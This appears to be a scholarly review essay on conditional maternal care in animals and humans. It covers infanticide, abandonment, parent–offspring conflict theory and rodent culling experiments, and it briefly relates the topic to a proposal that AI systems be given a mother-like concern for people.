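# Conditional parental care: when mothers withhold care, abandon or kill offspring, and what this means for parental care as a model for AI

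## What it means to say that parental care is conditional

Parental care is anything parents do, beyond passing on their genes, that helps their young survive, such as building nests, guarding eggs, carrying, feeding and teaching. Among mammals, mothers provide most of it. Sear notes in *Parenting and families* that males give direct care in fewer than 5 per cent of mammal species. Since the 1970s, scientists have collected a good deal of evidence that mothers in many species, including humans, give more care to some offspring than to others, and that they sometimes give none, or abandon or kill the infant. Scientists had long thought of a mother's care as close to automatic. The evidence shows that it varies with food, the help she can expect, her own age and health, and the infant's prospects.

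One such case comes from the Yanomami, who forage and garden in the Amazon. A woman named Bahimi was pregnant when the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon began his fieldwork, and she killed the baby, a boy, at birth. She told Chagnon in tears that she had no choice. She was still nursing her youngest child, Ariwari, and competition for her milk would have exposed him to the dangers of early weaning. Quillette's *Burying a Child* (2018) reprints Chagnon's account beside a similar one from the Ache, hunter-gatherers of Paraguay. An Ache man named Kuchingi told the anthropologists Kim Hill and Ana Magdalena Hurtado that his mother had killed the brother born soon after him because someone warned her that she would not have enough milk for Kuchingi.

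Both accounts are somewhat removed from the act. Kuchingi was a small child at the time, and Bahimi's reasons are known only through Chagnon, a fieldworker whose reliability others dispute. A critic writing for Survival International, which campaigns for the rights of tribal peoples, objects that his first book asserted female infanticide among the Yanomami without evidence. That objection does not apply directly to Bahimi's case, since her baby was a boy and Chagnon was describing one particular birth, but it is a reason not to rely much on her case alone.

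If Chagnon understood her correctly, though, Bahimi killed one child partly out of devotion to another, Ariwari. Anyone asking how reliable parental care is therefore also has to ask what conditions it depends on.

### Investment, and the ways of withdrawing it

In *Parental Investment and Sexual Selection* (1972), the biologist Robert Trivers defined parental investment as anything a parent does for one offspring that raises its chance of surviving but reduces the parent's ability to invest in other offspring. He measured the size of an investment by how much it reduced the parent's ability to produce other young, regardless of how much energy it took or how much it helped the offspring. A parent that defends its brood against a predator, for example, may use little energy but invests heavily if it runs a high risk of death. If Bahimi had nursed the newborn, the size of her investment would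 have been the harm to Ariwari and any later children, however much milk she gave.

In 1991 the zoologist Tim Clutton-Brock widened the definition to cover, as Sear explains, care that reduces any component of the parent's fitness (its genetic contribution to later generations), including its mating success and the upkeep of its own body. His definition counts a mother as investing if she loses body condition while nursing, whereas Trivers's also requires that the loss leave her with less for other offspring. The narrower definition fits most cases of withheld care, because the competing demand on the mother's resources usually comes from other offspring, living or future.

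Such demands are unusually heavy for women. Other great ape mothers support one infant until it can feed itself, according to *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (2023), and can commit themselves to each in turn. Women have another baby while their earlier children still need adults to feed them; Sear describes human offspring as "stacked". In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family* (2001), the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy cites an estimate that it takes ten to thirteen million calories to bring one child to independence, and argues that a foraging mother could not supply this alone.

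Parental care is conditional when whether a parent gives it, or how much, depends on cues about the infant, the parent or the surroundings. A mother who nurses a sickly twin slightly less than its sibling gives conditional care, and so does a mother who would leave that twin behind in a famine. Conditional care can still be very reliable if the cues that would end it almost never occur. An observer could then watch a mother for years without learning that her care is conditional.

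Parental care can end in several ways. Abandonment means leaving a dependent infant for good, whether in a forest, where it will die, or at a hospital door, where it may survive. Selective neglect means giving one child less food, medicine or attention than its siblings, which raises its risk of death. Infanticide is the killing of dependent young by a member of the same species, and neonaticide is the killing of an infant within about a day of birth. An Italian study offers some reason to distinguish neonaticide from later killings. The psychologists Andrea Ciani and Lilybeth Fontanesi studied 110 mothers who had killed 123 of their children between 1976 and 2010. They found no psychopathology in the mothers who had killed newborns, Jordana Cepelewicz reports in Nautilus. Their sample could include only killings that were discovered.

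Some biologists would draw these lines elsewhere. In *Comparative and Evolutionary Perspectives on Infanticide*, the introduction to a 1984 volume, Hrdy and Hausfater set out the conventional definition of infanticide, which covers only behaviour that contributes directly to the immediate death of an embryo or newborn. They preferred, at least for a few years of research, a much broader one: any lethal cutting short of parental investment by members of the same species. On that definition, contraception, abortion, killing a newborn and underfeeding a five-year-old are related events that differ in how far reproduction has gone when investment stops. The broader definition is useful for theory because a parent faces the same trade-off at each point, but it is much less useful for weighing evidence. We can learn little about killed newborns or underfed children from a count that combines them,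 and combining them hides a difference in intention that matters a great deal when the parent is a person.

### Who kills, and who gains

Mothers commit only some of the infanticide in nature. In *Infanticide among animals*, a review of many species, Hrdy found no single explanation for the behaviour and sorted cases by who kills and what the killer stands to gain. Hrdy and Hausfater turned this scheme into five classes, each with its own predictions.

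| Class | Usual killer | Relation to the infant | Killer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Either sex, at any age, if large enough to subdue the infant | Distant | Food |
| Competition for resources | Either sex, usually adult | Distant | More resources for the killer and its kin |
| Sexual selection | An adult of the sex that invests less in young, typically a male | Distant; the infant is unweaned | An extra opportunity to breed |
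| Parental manipulation | A parent, typically the mother | Close | More surviving descendants for one or both parents |
| Social pathology | An adult that responds to social disturbance with aggression | Any | None |

The best-known example of sexually selected infanticide is the Hanuman langur, an Indian monkey that Hrdy studied at Mount Abu. Nursing suppresses ovulation, so a male who has just taken over a troop can breed sooner if the females lose their unweaned infants. Cepelewicz recounts in Nautilus that the males Hrdy observed never attacked their own offspring. Females also kill the young of others. Hrdy and Hausfater write that adult females are the main killers of young among ground squirrels, and that a mother who loses her litter often leaves her burrow, which the killer can then use.

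Only parental manipulation bears directly on parental care. A male langur that kills a rival's infant was never caring for it, and the infant's mother defends it against him. A species can therefore have a high rate of infanticide even though its mothers are devoted. In some animals, guarding may even have evolved because others would eat unguarded young. Hrdy and Hausfater discuss this possibility for amphibians that attend their eggs.

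"Parental manipulation" is the claim that, in certain circumstances, parents that eliminated a particular infant left more descendants over a lifetime, on average, than parents that tried to raise it. The infant might be handicapped, badly timed or one too many. The name is unfortunate because it suggests scheming. Because the claim is about averages, no single case can establish it. In 1984 Hrdy and Hausfater conceded that nobody had yet worked out the costs and benefits of infanticide to every party in any animal population. They nonetheless judged that infanticide in traditional human societies was mainly of this parental kind, whereas in most other mammals the killers were unrelated to the infant.

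### Why a behaviour exists and how it works

A claim about lifetime averages concerns why a behaviour exists, not what happens inside the animal. In *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, Thomas Scott-Phillips, Thomas Dickins and Stuart West use the standard terms for this distinction. An ultimate explanation covers why a behaviour exists, and a proximate explanation covers how it works. The two do not compete, and a full account needs both.

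The ultimate explanation of a mother's love is that women who became attached to their infants, most readily when the infant had a fair chance of living, would have left more surviving children than women who did not. The proximate explanation involves hormones, smells, memories and feelings. A baby's sucking releases oxytocin, which relaxes the mother, and raises her prolactin, which may make her more protective, though Hrdy notes that the evidence on prolactin and protectiveness comes from birds and laboratory rodents. A mother's love can be wholly sincere even if selection shaped when it arises.

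Nisa, a !Kung woman of the Kalahari, told her life story to the anthropologist Marjorie Shostak. Her people lost half their children before adulthood. All five of Nisa's children died, and Hrdy quotes her as saying that she "almost died of the pain". Her husband died just after the birth of one of them. In the extracts printed in Macmillan's *The Life and Words of an !Kung Woman*, she remembers wondering in her grief who would help her raise the newborn. Evolutionary theory gives that question great weight.

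Writing on the subject often blurs the distinction. In a 1995 essay summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *Mammal Mommie Dearests*, Hrdy herself wrote that mothers "have to factor in" food shortages and predators. In *Maternal Instincts* (2003), the journalist Claudia Dowling writes that mothers have made "calculated decisions" since the Pleistocene, and a reviewer in The New York Review of Books describes neglect and infanticide as possible strategies for maximising fertility. As ultimate explanations, these phrases are shorthand for what selection favoured, but they need separate evidence if they are meant to describe what a woman was thinking. Some women do deliberate. Hrdy suggests that two systems guide a human mother, one of conscious judgement about money, custom and the future, and one of touch and emotion. Bahimi's tears suggest that the two can conflict. Neither kind of explanation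 excuses a killing, and the fact that selection favoured a behaviour in some circumstances has no bearing on whether it was right.

### Neither automatic instinct nor social invention

Hrdy developed her view against two older ones. The people she calls essentialists thought a mother's devotion was a reflex, about as involuntary as labour contractions, so they considered a woman who abandoned her baby unnatural or ill. Hrdy connects this belief with Broadmoor, the British asylum for the criminally insane, where half of the women in the early twentieth century were held for infanticide. The essentialists had some evidence from other primates. Monkey and ape mothers carry their infants everywhere, sometimes for days after the infant has died, and as of 2001 Hrdy knew of no report of a wild monkey or ape mother deliberately injuring her own infant.

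Social constructionists drew the opposite conclusion from the historical record. The French historian Philippe Ariès, and after him Edward Shorter and Elisabeth Badinter, doubted that mother love was natural, because eighteenth-century Parisians sent most of their newborns away to wet-nurses. The anthropologist Nancy Scheper-Hughes, who worked with very poor mothers in Brazilian shanty towns, concluded that maternal love was a "Bourgeois Myth" that societies produce in different forms or not at all.

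On Hrdy's reading, both camps believed that other animals nurture their young automatically. If that were true, a human mother who failed to do so would either have a personal defect or belong to a species that no longer relied on instinct. Hrdy rejects this belief. Underweight prairie dog mothers abandon their litters at birth. In a colony of cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys that usually bear twins, mothers abandoned their infants 12 per cent of the time when older offspring helped them and 57 per cent of the time when they had no help. Dowling reports that Hrdy's own dog had sixteen pups and kept pushing the runt away from the teat, however often Hrdy put it back. The dog is only an anecdote, and the tamarins were captive, but a difference of 45 percentage points between mothers in the same colony is hard to explain if maternal care is automatic.

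In place of both views, Hrdy proposes that mothers have a set of evolved responses, rather than a single "maternal instinct", that make them more or less likely to commit themselves as circumstances change. For humans, she stresses whether the mother has help. A tamarin mother cannot carry her babies alone, because together they weigh a fifth of what she does. Human children also need more than one person can provide, though in a different way. Hrdy infers that humans evolved as cooperative breeders, species in which alloparents (anyone other than the parents who helps to raise the young) share the work. According to *The emergence of emotionally modern humans*, humans and the tamarin–marmoset family are the only primates in which alloparents add extensively to the food that parents provide.

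Mortality records give this some support. Sear describes a review she wrote with Ruth Mace of societies without modern medicine or contraception. Children who lost their mother in the first year or two were far more likely to die, but those over two often survived remarkably well, so somebody else was feeding them. The father's absence raised child mortality in only 7 of 22 studies, so that person was not reliably the father.

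The inference about human origins is weaker than the tamarin figures. It rests on a likeness between two distantly related groups of primates, and nobody can observe how ancestral mothers behaved when help failed. A theory that mothers respond to circumstances can also fit any outcome, whether a mother keeps her baby or abandons it, unless it names the relevant circumstances beforehand. Hrdy does name several, including the mother's youth, closely spaced births and above all a lack of support, which makes her view more testable than the claim that mothers vary.

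The question is also relevant to artificial intelligence. In 2025, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give advanced AI systems something like a mother's concern for her child, so that the systems would protect people even after surpassing them. In this parental care template, a parent's concern for a child is the model for an AI system's concern for people. How much to hope for from the template depends partly on when parents care for their offspring and when they do not.

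The evidence on that point is of several kinds, with different weaknesses:

- Theory can work out when a parent would gain by withholding care. It cannot show that any animal behaves accordingly.
- Experiments on rodents, in which researchers change the food supply, the size of the litter or the activity of brain cells, come closest to establishing causes. But the animals live in cages, and a mouse is a poor stand-in for a woman.
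- Field studies deal with animals living under natural conditions. Observers seldom see a wild mammal kill an infant, and often have only a disappearance to go on.
- Long-term studies follow the same mothers for years and can test whether effort rises with age. Weak mothers tend to die early, so the old ones in the sample were probably never typical.
- Colony records, together with cross-fostering (moving infants between mothers at birth to separate inheritance from rearing), can trace abusive mothering across generations of monkeys. The numbers are small and captivity may itself contribute to the abuse.
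- Ethnography preserves the reasons that people give. Those reasons pass through memory, translation and often a single fieldworker, as Bahimi's did.
- Archives offer very large numbers, but the clerks who wrote down admissions and deaths rarely recorded why a mother had come.
- Surveys and family records reach ordinary households. They mostly yield correlations, and a sick child who gets less care may be sick because of it.
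- Clinical studies and criminal cases describe individual mothers in detail, but only those who came to the notice of a doctor or the police.

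## Theory: when a parent gains by withholding care

By Trivers's definition, whatever a mother invests in one offspring leaves her less for the others. Whether selection favours the investment depends on how the gain to that offspring compares with the loss to the others. Biologists compare the two using a rule that William Hamilton published in 1964 to explain why animals help their relatives.

### Hamilton's rule

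Suppose that a gene makes an animal help its sibling at some cost to itself. The helper's prospects fall, but the sibling's rise, and the sibling may carry a copy of the same gene. The gene spreads if

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, the probability that a rare gene in one of them is also in the other. If helping lowers the animal's own chance of surviving by 0.2 and raises a full sibling's by 0.5, the gene spreads, because half of 0.5 is 0.25. For a half-sibling the left-hand side is only 0.125, and the gene dies out.

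Bergstrom and Bergstrom (2000), in *Does Mother Nature Punish Rotten Kids?*, derive r for two offspring of one mother from the way genes are inherited. If the first offspring got a rare gene from its mother, the second has an even chance of carrying it. If the gene came from the father, the second has an even chance of carrying it when the two share a father, and almost none when they do not. Averaging over maternal and paternal genes gives r = (1 + s)/4, where s is the probability that the two share a father. So r is 1/2 under strict monogamy and 1/4 if every offspring has a different father.

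Hamilton wrote that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' fitness according to how closely they are related to it. The word "seem" matters because the rule is about which genes become common, and an animal can behave as the rule predicts without knowing who its relatives are.

### Where parent and offspring disagree

In 1974 Trivers applied this reasoning to parents and their young. Suppose a mother could give her present offspring a little more care, such as another month of milk. B is the resulting rise in that offspring's chance of surviving, and C is the resulting fall in the number of its siblings, many of them not yet born, who can be expected to survive.

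1. Any gene of the mother's has an even chance of being in each of her offspring. The extra milk therefore adds B/2 surviving copies of the gene and removes C/2. The halves cancel, so selection on mothers favours giving as long as B is greater than C.
2. A gene in the present offspring is certain to be in the one that benefits, but has only the probability r of being in a sibling that pays. Selection on offspring favours taking the milk as long as B is greater than rC.
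3. With full siblings r is 1/2, so the offspring gains until C exceeds 2B. With half-siblings r is 1/4, and it gains until C exceeds 4B.

The evolutionary biologist David Haig (2014), in *Troubled sleep*, writes the range in which mother and offspring disagree as r < B/C < 1. Both gain if she gives care when B/C is above that range, and both gain if she stops when it is below.

For example, let the benefit to the infant, B, be 0.30 and the loss to later siblings, C, be 0.40. A mother who gives the milk loses a net 0.10 of a surviving offspring, so selection favours refusing. For genes in the infant, the loss to full siblings counts at half its size, 0.20, which is less than the benefit, so selection favours demanding the milk. If the later siblings will have a different father, the loss counts at only a quarter, 0.10. If the benefit then fell to 0.15, selection would still favour demanding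 the milk, but an infant with full siblings would do better to stop.

For much of infancy, mother and infant have little reason to disagree, because milk helps a newborn so much that B is well above C. B falls as the infant learns to feed itself, and C rises as the mother's next pregnancy comes due. Bergstrom and Bergstrom illustrate this with an imaginary breed of sheep in which each ewe has one lamb a year for two years. The longer she nurses the first lamb, the more likely it is to survive the winter and the less likely the second is to survive at all. The ewe does best to wean the first lamb at the age when another day of milk would help it as much as it would harm the second. If the lambs are full siblings, the first does best to keep nursing past that age, until another day of milk would help it only half as much as it would harm the second.

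Whether a mother gains by withholding care depends on B and C, but not on r. If all her offspring were clones, r would be 1 and she and they would never disagree, but she would still gain by stopping care once C exceeded B. Parent–offspring conflict is therefore a separate claim from conditional care, and a species could show very little conflict but a great deal of conditional care.

### A newborn and a toddler

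The figures in this example are invented. A woman gives birth while nursing a toddler. If she keeps the newborn, it has a 0.4 chance of surviving, and the toddler, who must share her milk and attention, has a 0.5 chance. If she gives the newborn up, the toddler's chance rises to 0.8, and she gains an average of 0.3 surviving children because she can conceive again sooner.

| Choice | Newborn | Toddler | Earlier next birth | Expected survivors |
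|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the newborn, without help | 0.4 | 0.5 | none | 0.9 |
| Gives the newborn up | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.1 |
| Keeps the newborn, with help | 0.6 | 0.75 | none | 1.35 |

Without help, women who gave up a newborn in this position would on average leave more surviving children than women who kept it, and selection would favour whatever feelings or responses led them to give it up. Suppose the woman's mother moves in and brings food. If that raises the two children's chances of survival to 0.6 and 0.75, a total of 1.35, keeping the newborn becomes the better course, although the infant itself is no stronger. The grandmother's help might also benefit the toddler if the woman gave the newborn up. But even if the toddler were certain to survive, the total from giving up the newborn would be only 1.3, unless the help also improved the next child's chances.

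In Trivers's terms, the same figures give a B of 0.4 without help, which is the newborn's chance if its mother keeps it. C is 0.6, the sum of the toddler's loss of 0.3 and the 0.3 from the earlier birth. B/C is about 0.67, so if all the children are full siblings, the mother's genetic interests differ from the newborn's. If the newborn's chance were only 0.2, B/C would be one third, and even genes in the newborn would leave more copies if the mother gave it up. With help, B rises to 0.6 and C falls to 0.35, and the conflict disappears.

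We can't infer from this what the woman feels or what she ought to do. The total also doesn't show how many children die. Haig cites figures from rural Senegal, where 16 per cent of children died in their second year if their mother gave birth again during that year, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. Families with closely spaced births may be poorer or sicker to begin with, so the new baby may not account for the whole difference. But even if it did, short intervals could still produce the most survivors. Haig quotes a monograph on the Ache, the hunter-gatherers among whom Kuchingi grew up, which found that the extra births more than made up for the extra deaths. A World Fertility Survey report reached a similar conclusion and added that "it is hard to recommend a pattern with such disastrous human consequences".

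Haig (2014) points out in *Interbirth intervals* that women often conceive again sooner than they would like. If selection shaped how soon fertility returns after a birth, the interval they prefer between births is longer than the one that left their ancestors with the most descendants. A mother's body can therefore cut short her investment in one child in favour of the next, against her wishes.

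### Conflict in pregnancy

Trivers suggested that the conflict between mother and offspring might begin before birth, and might be more intense over birth weight than over nursing in the weeks afterwards (quoted in *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, 2025). About two decades later, Haig developed this idea in *Genetic conflicts in human pregnancy* (1993). Mother and fetus both gain from a successful pregnancy, but selection favours fetal genes that draw more nutrients than is best for the mother's lifetime reproduction, and maternal genes that limit the flow. Each change on one side favours a countermeasure on the other, so both should escalate over evolutionary time.

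Blood sugar is Haig's best-known example. The placenta grows from the embryo and releases hormones into the mother's blood. Haig proposes that some of these hormones make her tissues less responsive to insulin, which leaves more sugar in her blood for the fetus. Her body responds by making more insulin, and if it cannot make enough, she develops gestational diabetes. He explains preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, similarly. A poorly nourished fetus may improve its supply by raising the resistance in the rest of the mother's circulation, so that more of her blood flows through the placenta.

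According to *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth*, the placenta releases large quantities of growth-promoting hormones that seem to have very little net effect on the mother, because her tissues counteract them. This would be puzzling if pregnancy were purely cooperative. Haig's account would explain it, since a long escalation should produce large opposing forces that nearly cancel. The evidence is indirect, though. Thirty years after Haig's paper, *Fetal manipulation of maternal metabolism is a critical function* (2023) noted that nobody had yet shown directly that placental hormones manipulate the mother's resources, and reported such a role for a gene called *Igf2*.

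*Igf2* is an imprinted gene, so its activity depends on which parent it came from. A fetus's paternal genes are less likely than its maternal genes to be in the mother's other offspring, who may have different fathers, so selection should favour paternal copies that take more from her. In *Troubled sleep*, Haig finds support for this in two rare disorders of one cluster of imprinted genes. Infants who lack the father's copy have Prader–Willi syndrome, suck feebly and sleep a great deal. Infants who lack the mother's copy have Angelman syndrome and wake often at night. Frequent night suckling delays the mother's next conception, so Haig infers that the father's genes promote waking because an infant gains from a longer wait before the next sibling. However, both syndromes disturb development in many other ways, and the difference in sleep could be a side effect.

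Some conflict accounts of pregnancy have failed. According to one, nausea is worst when an embryo is barely good enough for the mother's body to accept, because such an embryo must signal so strongly that it makes her ill. Poor embryos should then be associated with nausea, but *Proximate and ultimate causes of pregnancy sickness* (2025) reports that they are not.

If Haig is right about insulin, a mother's body limits what it gives her child before birth, even if she is unaware of it.

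### Alexander's objection

The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that offspring could not win conflicts with their parents. He called his idea parental manipulation, a phrase Hrdy and Hausfater later used for killing by parents. He used the idea partly to explain insect societies, according to *Parent-Offspring Conflict and Manipulation* (2013).

His first argument was that a gene that makes a child take more than is good for its parent will also be in that child's own children, who will take too much from their parent in turn, so the gene must decline over the generations. Richard Dawkins replied that this disadvantage was real but too small to decide whether the gene spreads. Bergstrom and Bergstrom prove the point by following a rare gene through a family, and their method works with the figures used above, 0.30 and 0.40.

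Suppose that first-born offspring can take the extra milk, and that a rare gene makes them do so. Half of its carriers are first-born, and each gains 0.30. The other half are second-born, and they lose 0.20 on average, because their elder siblings have an even chance of carrying the gene and taking 0.40 from them. The gene therefore spreads, although every mother whose first-born carries it loses 0.10 of a surviving offspring. Once everyone has the gene, every second-born loses the full 0.40 and the whole population is worse off, which is the disadvantage Alexander had noticed. A rare gene for restraint could not reverse this, because its first-born carriers would give up 0.30 and its second-born carriers would gain only 0.20 on average. Alexander accepted Dawkins's reply in 1979.

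His second argument was that parents are bigger and stronger and control the food. The economist Gary Becker made a similar case about human households in the same year. Becker argued that if a rich and benevolent parent shares out the family's income, selfish children do best by raising the total.

Biologists have offered two replies. Dawkins suggested that an offspring knows better than its parent how hungry it is and can exaggerate. Amotz Zahavi suggested that a chick can blackmail its parent by screaming until it is fed. The noise may attract a predator, so the parent does better to feed the chick. In the Bergstroms' example, a lamb makes a similar threat. If a ewe weans her first lamb too early, it bleats until a wolf eats it. A lamb that could reason would not carry out this threat, but lambs can inherit the response and act on it without reasoning.

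In the model, which weaning age persists depends on how the sheep inherit their behaviour. If separate genes, inherited independently, control how lambs demand milk and how ewes offer it, and only one changes at a time, any weaning age between the ewe's best and the lamb's best can persist. If the two behaviours are always inherited together, only the ewe's best age persists. In that case, a new gene can make ewes refuse milk early and also make lambs accept the refusal. A ewe with the gene loses some first-born lambs to wolves, but only those that did not inherit it, so the gene can spread even while its carriers raise fewer lambs than other ewes.

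Alexander's conclusion therefore holds under some genetic conditions but not others. His argument from strength seems most convincing for abandonment at birth. An infant can threaten its mother with its own death only while she is still trying to keep it alive. A mother who has abandoned a newborn has already accepted that loss, so its screams give her no further reason to come back.

### How far interests differ, and who prevails

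Bergstrom and Bergstrom separate the extent of a conflict from its resolution. They call the extent the "battleground", a term they take from a 1995 review by the biologist Charles Godfray. A battleground model describes only what would be best for the parent and what would be best for the offspring. A resolution model also specifies what each side can do and what it knows about the other, and researchers use it to find behaviour that would persist. Godfray acknowledged that many biologists were dissatisfied with how few testable predictions the theory had produced, and he hoped that resolution models would do better.

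The difference between the amount of care that is best for a parent and the amount that is best for its offspring can be small. *Adaptive variability in the duration of critical windows of plasticity* (2014) applies a model of Haig's to the length of maternal care in infancy. If stopping care a little earlier or later than her best time sharply reduces a mother's reproductive success, the infant's best time must be close to hers. The two times can be far apart if her success falls only slowly. In earwigs, whose mothers feed their young, *Parent–offspring conflict and the genetic trade-offs shaping parental investment* (2015) found only weak evidence of conflict after hatching.

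Models of how this conflict is resolved have also had problems. In Godfray's model, begging itself reduces a chick's fitness, so only a hungry chick gains overall by begging hard, and the parent can rely on the signal. Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton (1998), in *Instability of signaling resolution models of parent–offspring conflict*, simulated the evolution of this system and found that the population soon left the predicted equilibrium. *Resource allocation is determined by both parents and offspring* (2020), a study of burying beetles, suggests that begging may not be a sign of conflict. If parent and young want nearly the same amount of care, begging may only help the parent match its care to their needs. Few studies have found the conflict in nature, according to *Parent–offspring conflict and its outcome under uni-and biparental care* (2022), and it is usually unclear whether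 the parent's or the offspring's optimum prevails, because both are hard to measure.

The mathematics of parent–offspring conflict is considerably stronger than the evidence for it. Conditional care is easier to test, because researchers can check whether mothers give less when the benefit of care (B) falls relative to its cost (C), without first working out what would be best for the infant.

### Predictions that evidence can test

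The theory yields at least five predictions about when mothers should reduce or end their care. By the same reasoning, parents in species that bear litters can gain from brood reduction, which means raising fewer young so that each does better.

| Cue | Effect on B and C | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infant's quality | B is small if care can do little for the infant | Mothers give least to infants whom care helps least | Mothers give such infants as much as any other, even when siblings suffer for it |
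| Food | Scarcity raises C | Mothers withdraw care more often when food is short | Well-fed and hungry mothers withdraw it equally often |
| Help | Helpers lower C and may raise B | Mothers without help withdraw care more often | Help makes no difference to how often they do |
| Spacing of births | A new infant soon after the last one raises C | Mothers withdraw care more often after a short interval | The interval makes no difference |
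| Parent's age | An older mother has fewer later offspring to lose, so C is lower | Older mothers persist more than younger ones | Age makes no difference among mothers in similar condition |

The prediction about infant quality is the easiest to misread, because B is how much care improves an infant's chance of surviving, not the chance itself. Suppose care raises a sturdy infant's chance from 0.90 to 0.95, a frail one's from 0.30 to 0.60, and a desperately ill one's from 0.02 to 0.05. If the costs are equal, the theory predicts that the frail infant will get the most care. Researchers could therefore claim support for the theory whether they find that mothers favour strong infants or weak ones. Their results test it only if they have estimated beforehand how much difference care makes to each infant.

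*Selfish mothers indeed! Resource-dependent conflict over extended parental care in free-ranging dogs* sets out a model in which a mother's willingness to share food depends only on her pups' age. The model makes the testable prediction that better food will not change the share she keeps for herself. That prediction failed, since the conflict did depend on the resource, as the paper's title indicates.

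Even a mother who responds to the cue the theory predicts may do so for a different reason. A starving mother may stop nursing because she has run out of milk, whether or not selection favoured stopping. Researchers can test for this by checking whether mothers stop while they could still continue, and whether their other offspring then do better. The evolutionary explanation also requires that mothers who stopped in those circumstances left more surviving descendants than similar mothers who persisted. If they reliably left fewer, in conditions like those in which the behaviour evolved, the explanation would be wrong. It is fair to limit the test to such conditions, since a response that once left mothers with more descendants may no longer do so in a city or a cage, but the theory's defenders have to specify the conditions in advance.

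## Experiments with food and litter size: culling and eating young

Researchers can control how much a caged rodent mother eats and how many young she has to feed, then count the survivors. Many such experiments stem from the British ornithologist David Lack's argument, made in the mid-twentieth century, that parents raise as many young as the food supply allows. A bird has to lay before it can tell how much food there will be. According to Lack's brood-reduction hypothesis, parents therefore produce more young than they can usually raise and lose some if food is short. Many birds start incubating before they have laid the last egg, so the chicks hatch over several days, and the youngest and smallest starves first.

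A hypothetical example illustrates when bearing surplus young is worthwhile. Suppose a mother of five raises all of them in a good year. In a bad year, only one survives if all five keep sharing the food, but three survive if two die early. A mother of three raises all three in any year. If good and bad years are equally common, a mother who bears five and loses two early in bad years raises four on average. Without the early deaths she averages three, the same as if she had borne three. A surplus therefore helps only if the extra young took little energy to produce and, in bad years, die before they eat much food.

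Mammals may need substantial resources to produce extra young. Wilsterman, Bautista and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of Litter Size*, object that theories built on birds tend to ignore the burden of pregnancy. In the last four days before birth, a deer mouse fetus grows from 0.3 to 1.8 grams, and an average litter of five can add over 30 per cent to the mother's normal weight. Lack's wider claim about food is also hard to apply to mammals. He thought that birds lay more eggs at high latitudes because long summer days give them more time to forage, but some nocturnal mammals also have larger litters there, even though long days leave them less time to forage.

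### Hungry mothers

Li, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Restricted Feeding Affects Energy Metabolism in Lactating Striped Hamsters*, restricted the hours at which nursing mothers could eat. They randomly assigned 24 mothers to three equal groups. From the first day after birth, one group had food around the clock, one only during the twelve hours of light, and one only during the twelve hours of darkness. Striped hamsters are nocturnal and eat more than two thirds of their food at night. During their feeding hours, both restricted groups ate about as much as the unrestricted mothers did in the same hours, so they ate less per day.

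One mother died in each restricted group, which left 22. By weaning, at 21 days, both restricted groups had significantly smaller litters than the unrestricted group, and the effects on the pups' weight and survival were greater with daytime feeding. The statistical test of litter size is consistent with 22 litters in three groups, but the test of average pup weight is consistent with only 11 litters in two groups. A litter with no surviving pups has no average weight, so many litters had probably died out completely. If so, much of the loss was reproductive failure, whereas Lack's hypothesis is about losing some young to save the rest.

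Li and colleagues suggest that hungry mothers may protect their own bodies for later breeding, since the restricted mothers' body weight did not differ significantly from that of the others. They also suggest that the mothers may have made too little milk. The paper reports that mothers killed young, but its methods describe weighing the animals twice a day and do not mention filming them.

Two species can also respond differently to the same shortage. *Food, Sex, Time, and Effort in a Small Mammal* describes how Glenn Perrigo made deer mice and house mice work for their food while they raised litters. Perrigo and Bronson (1985) used a similar method with young mice in *Sex Differences in the Energy Allocation Strategies of House Mice*, making them turn a running wheel 200 or more times for each pellet. Deer mice tried to wean five or six pups however hard the work became, and the pups grew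 more and more stunted. House mice bore more pups than deer mice, but the mothers killed and ate young throughout the first twelve days of nursing.

House mice thus behaved much as Lack's hypothesis predicts, but deer mice did not. Stunting may harm young deer mice less than young house mice, which could make it worthwhile for a deer mouse to keep the whole litter. This explanation would fit the hypothesis, but it needs separate evidence.

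*Pre-breeding food restriction promotes the optimization of parental investment in house mice* compares mothers underfed before breeding with mothers that had eaten freely, and provides some evidence on whether the survivors of a reduced litter do better. Losing pups helped underfed mothers maintain their own condition, and their remaining pups did better. Among the well-fed, both mothers and remaining pups declined as litters shrank. The paper attributes this to "maternal optimism", meaning that good conditions before breeding had led these females to take on more than they could sustain. But the experimenters chose only the diets, not which litters shrank, so something else, such as illness in the mother, might explain both the lost pups and the condition of the rest.

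### Adding and removing pups

Experimenters can avoid that problem by changing the litter themselves. In a doctoral thesis at McMaster University, Day (1976) first observed 63 litters born to 21 golden hamsters under ordinary laboratory conditions. The probability that a mother would eat some of her young was 0.75, but each mother destroyed only a few. Four fifths of the losses came within five days of birth. The number a mother ate varied between litters, but the number she reared was fairly constant.

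Day then removed pups from some litters and added newborn foster pups to others. Mothers ate proportionally fewer pups from the reduced litters. Mothers given extra pups on the day of birth ate more, which brought the litter back towards its usual size. They seemed to judge how many pups they had by smell and the stimulation of nursing. Day concluded that a hamster bears more young than she will rear and culls the litter to a size she can manage.

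Larger litters might also lose more pups simply because each gets less milk. Day's results on timing count somewhat against this. The later Day added pups, the less likely the mother was to compensate by eating more pups, and Day traced the change to the mother's internal state, not the pups' age. If extra pups died only because they were frail, newborns should have been just as likely to die with a mother who had given birth some days earlier. But such a mother might have had more milk to give them.

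In *Pup cannibalism*, Day and Galef (1977) tested six supposed causes of cannibalism in five experiments with 157 golden hamsters, including extreme litter size, illness in the pups and the mother's inexperience. None had much influence on how often mothers destroyed pups, and more than 75 per cent of mothers ate part of their litters in every condition. These results are compatible with the thesis if litter size affects how many pups a mother eats but not whether she eats any.

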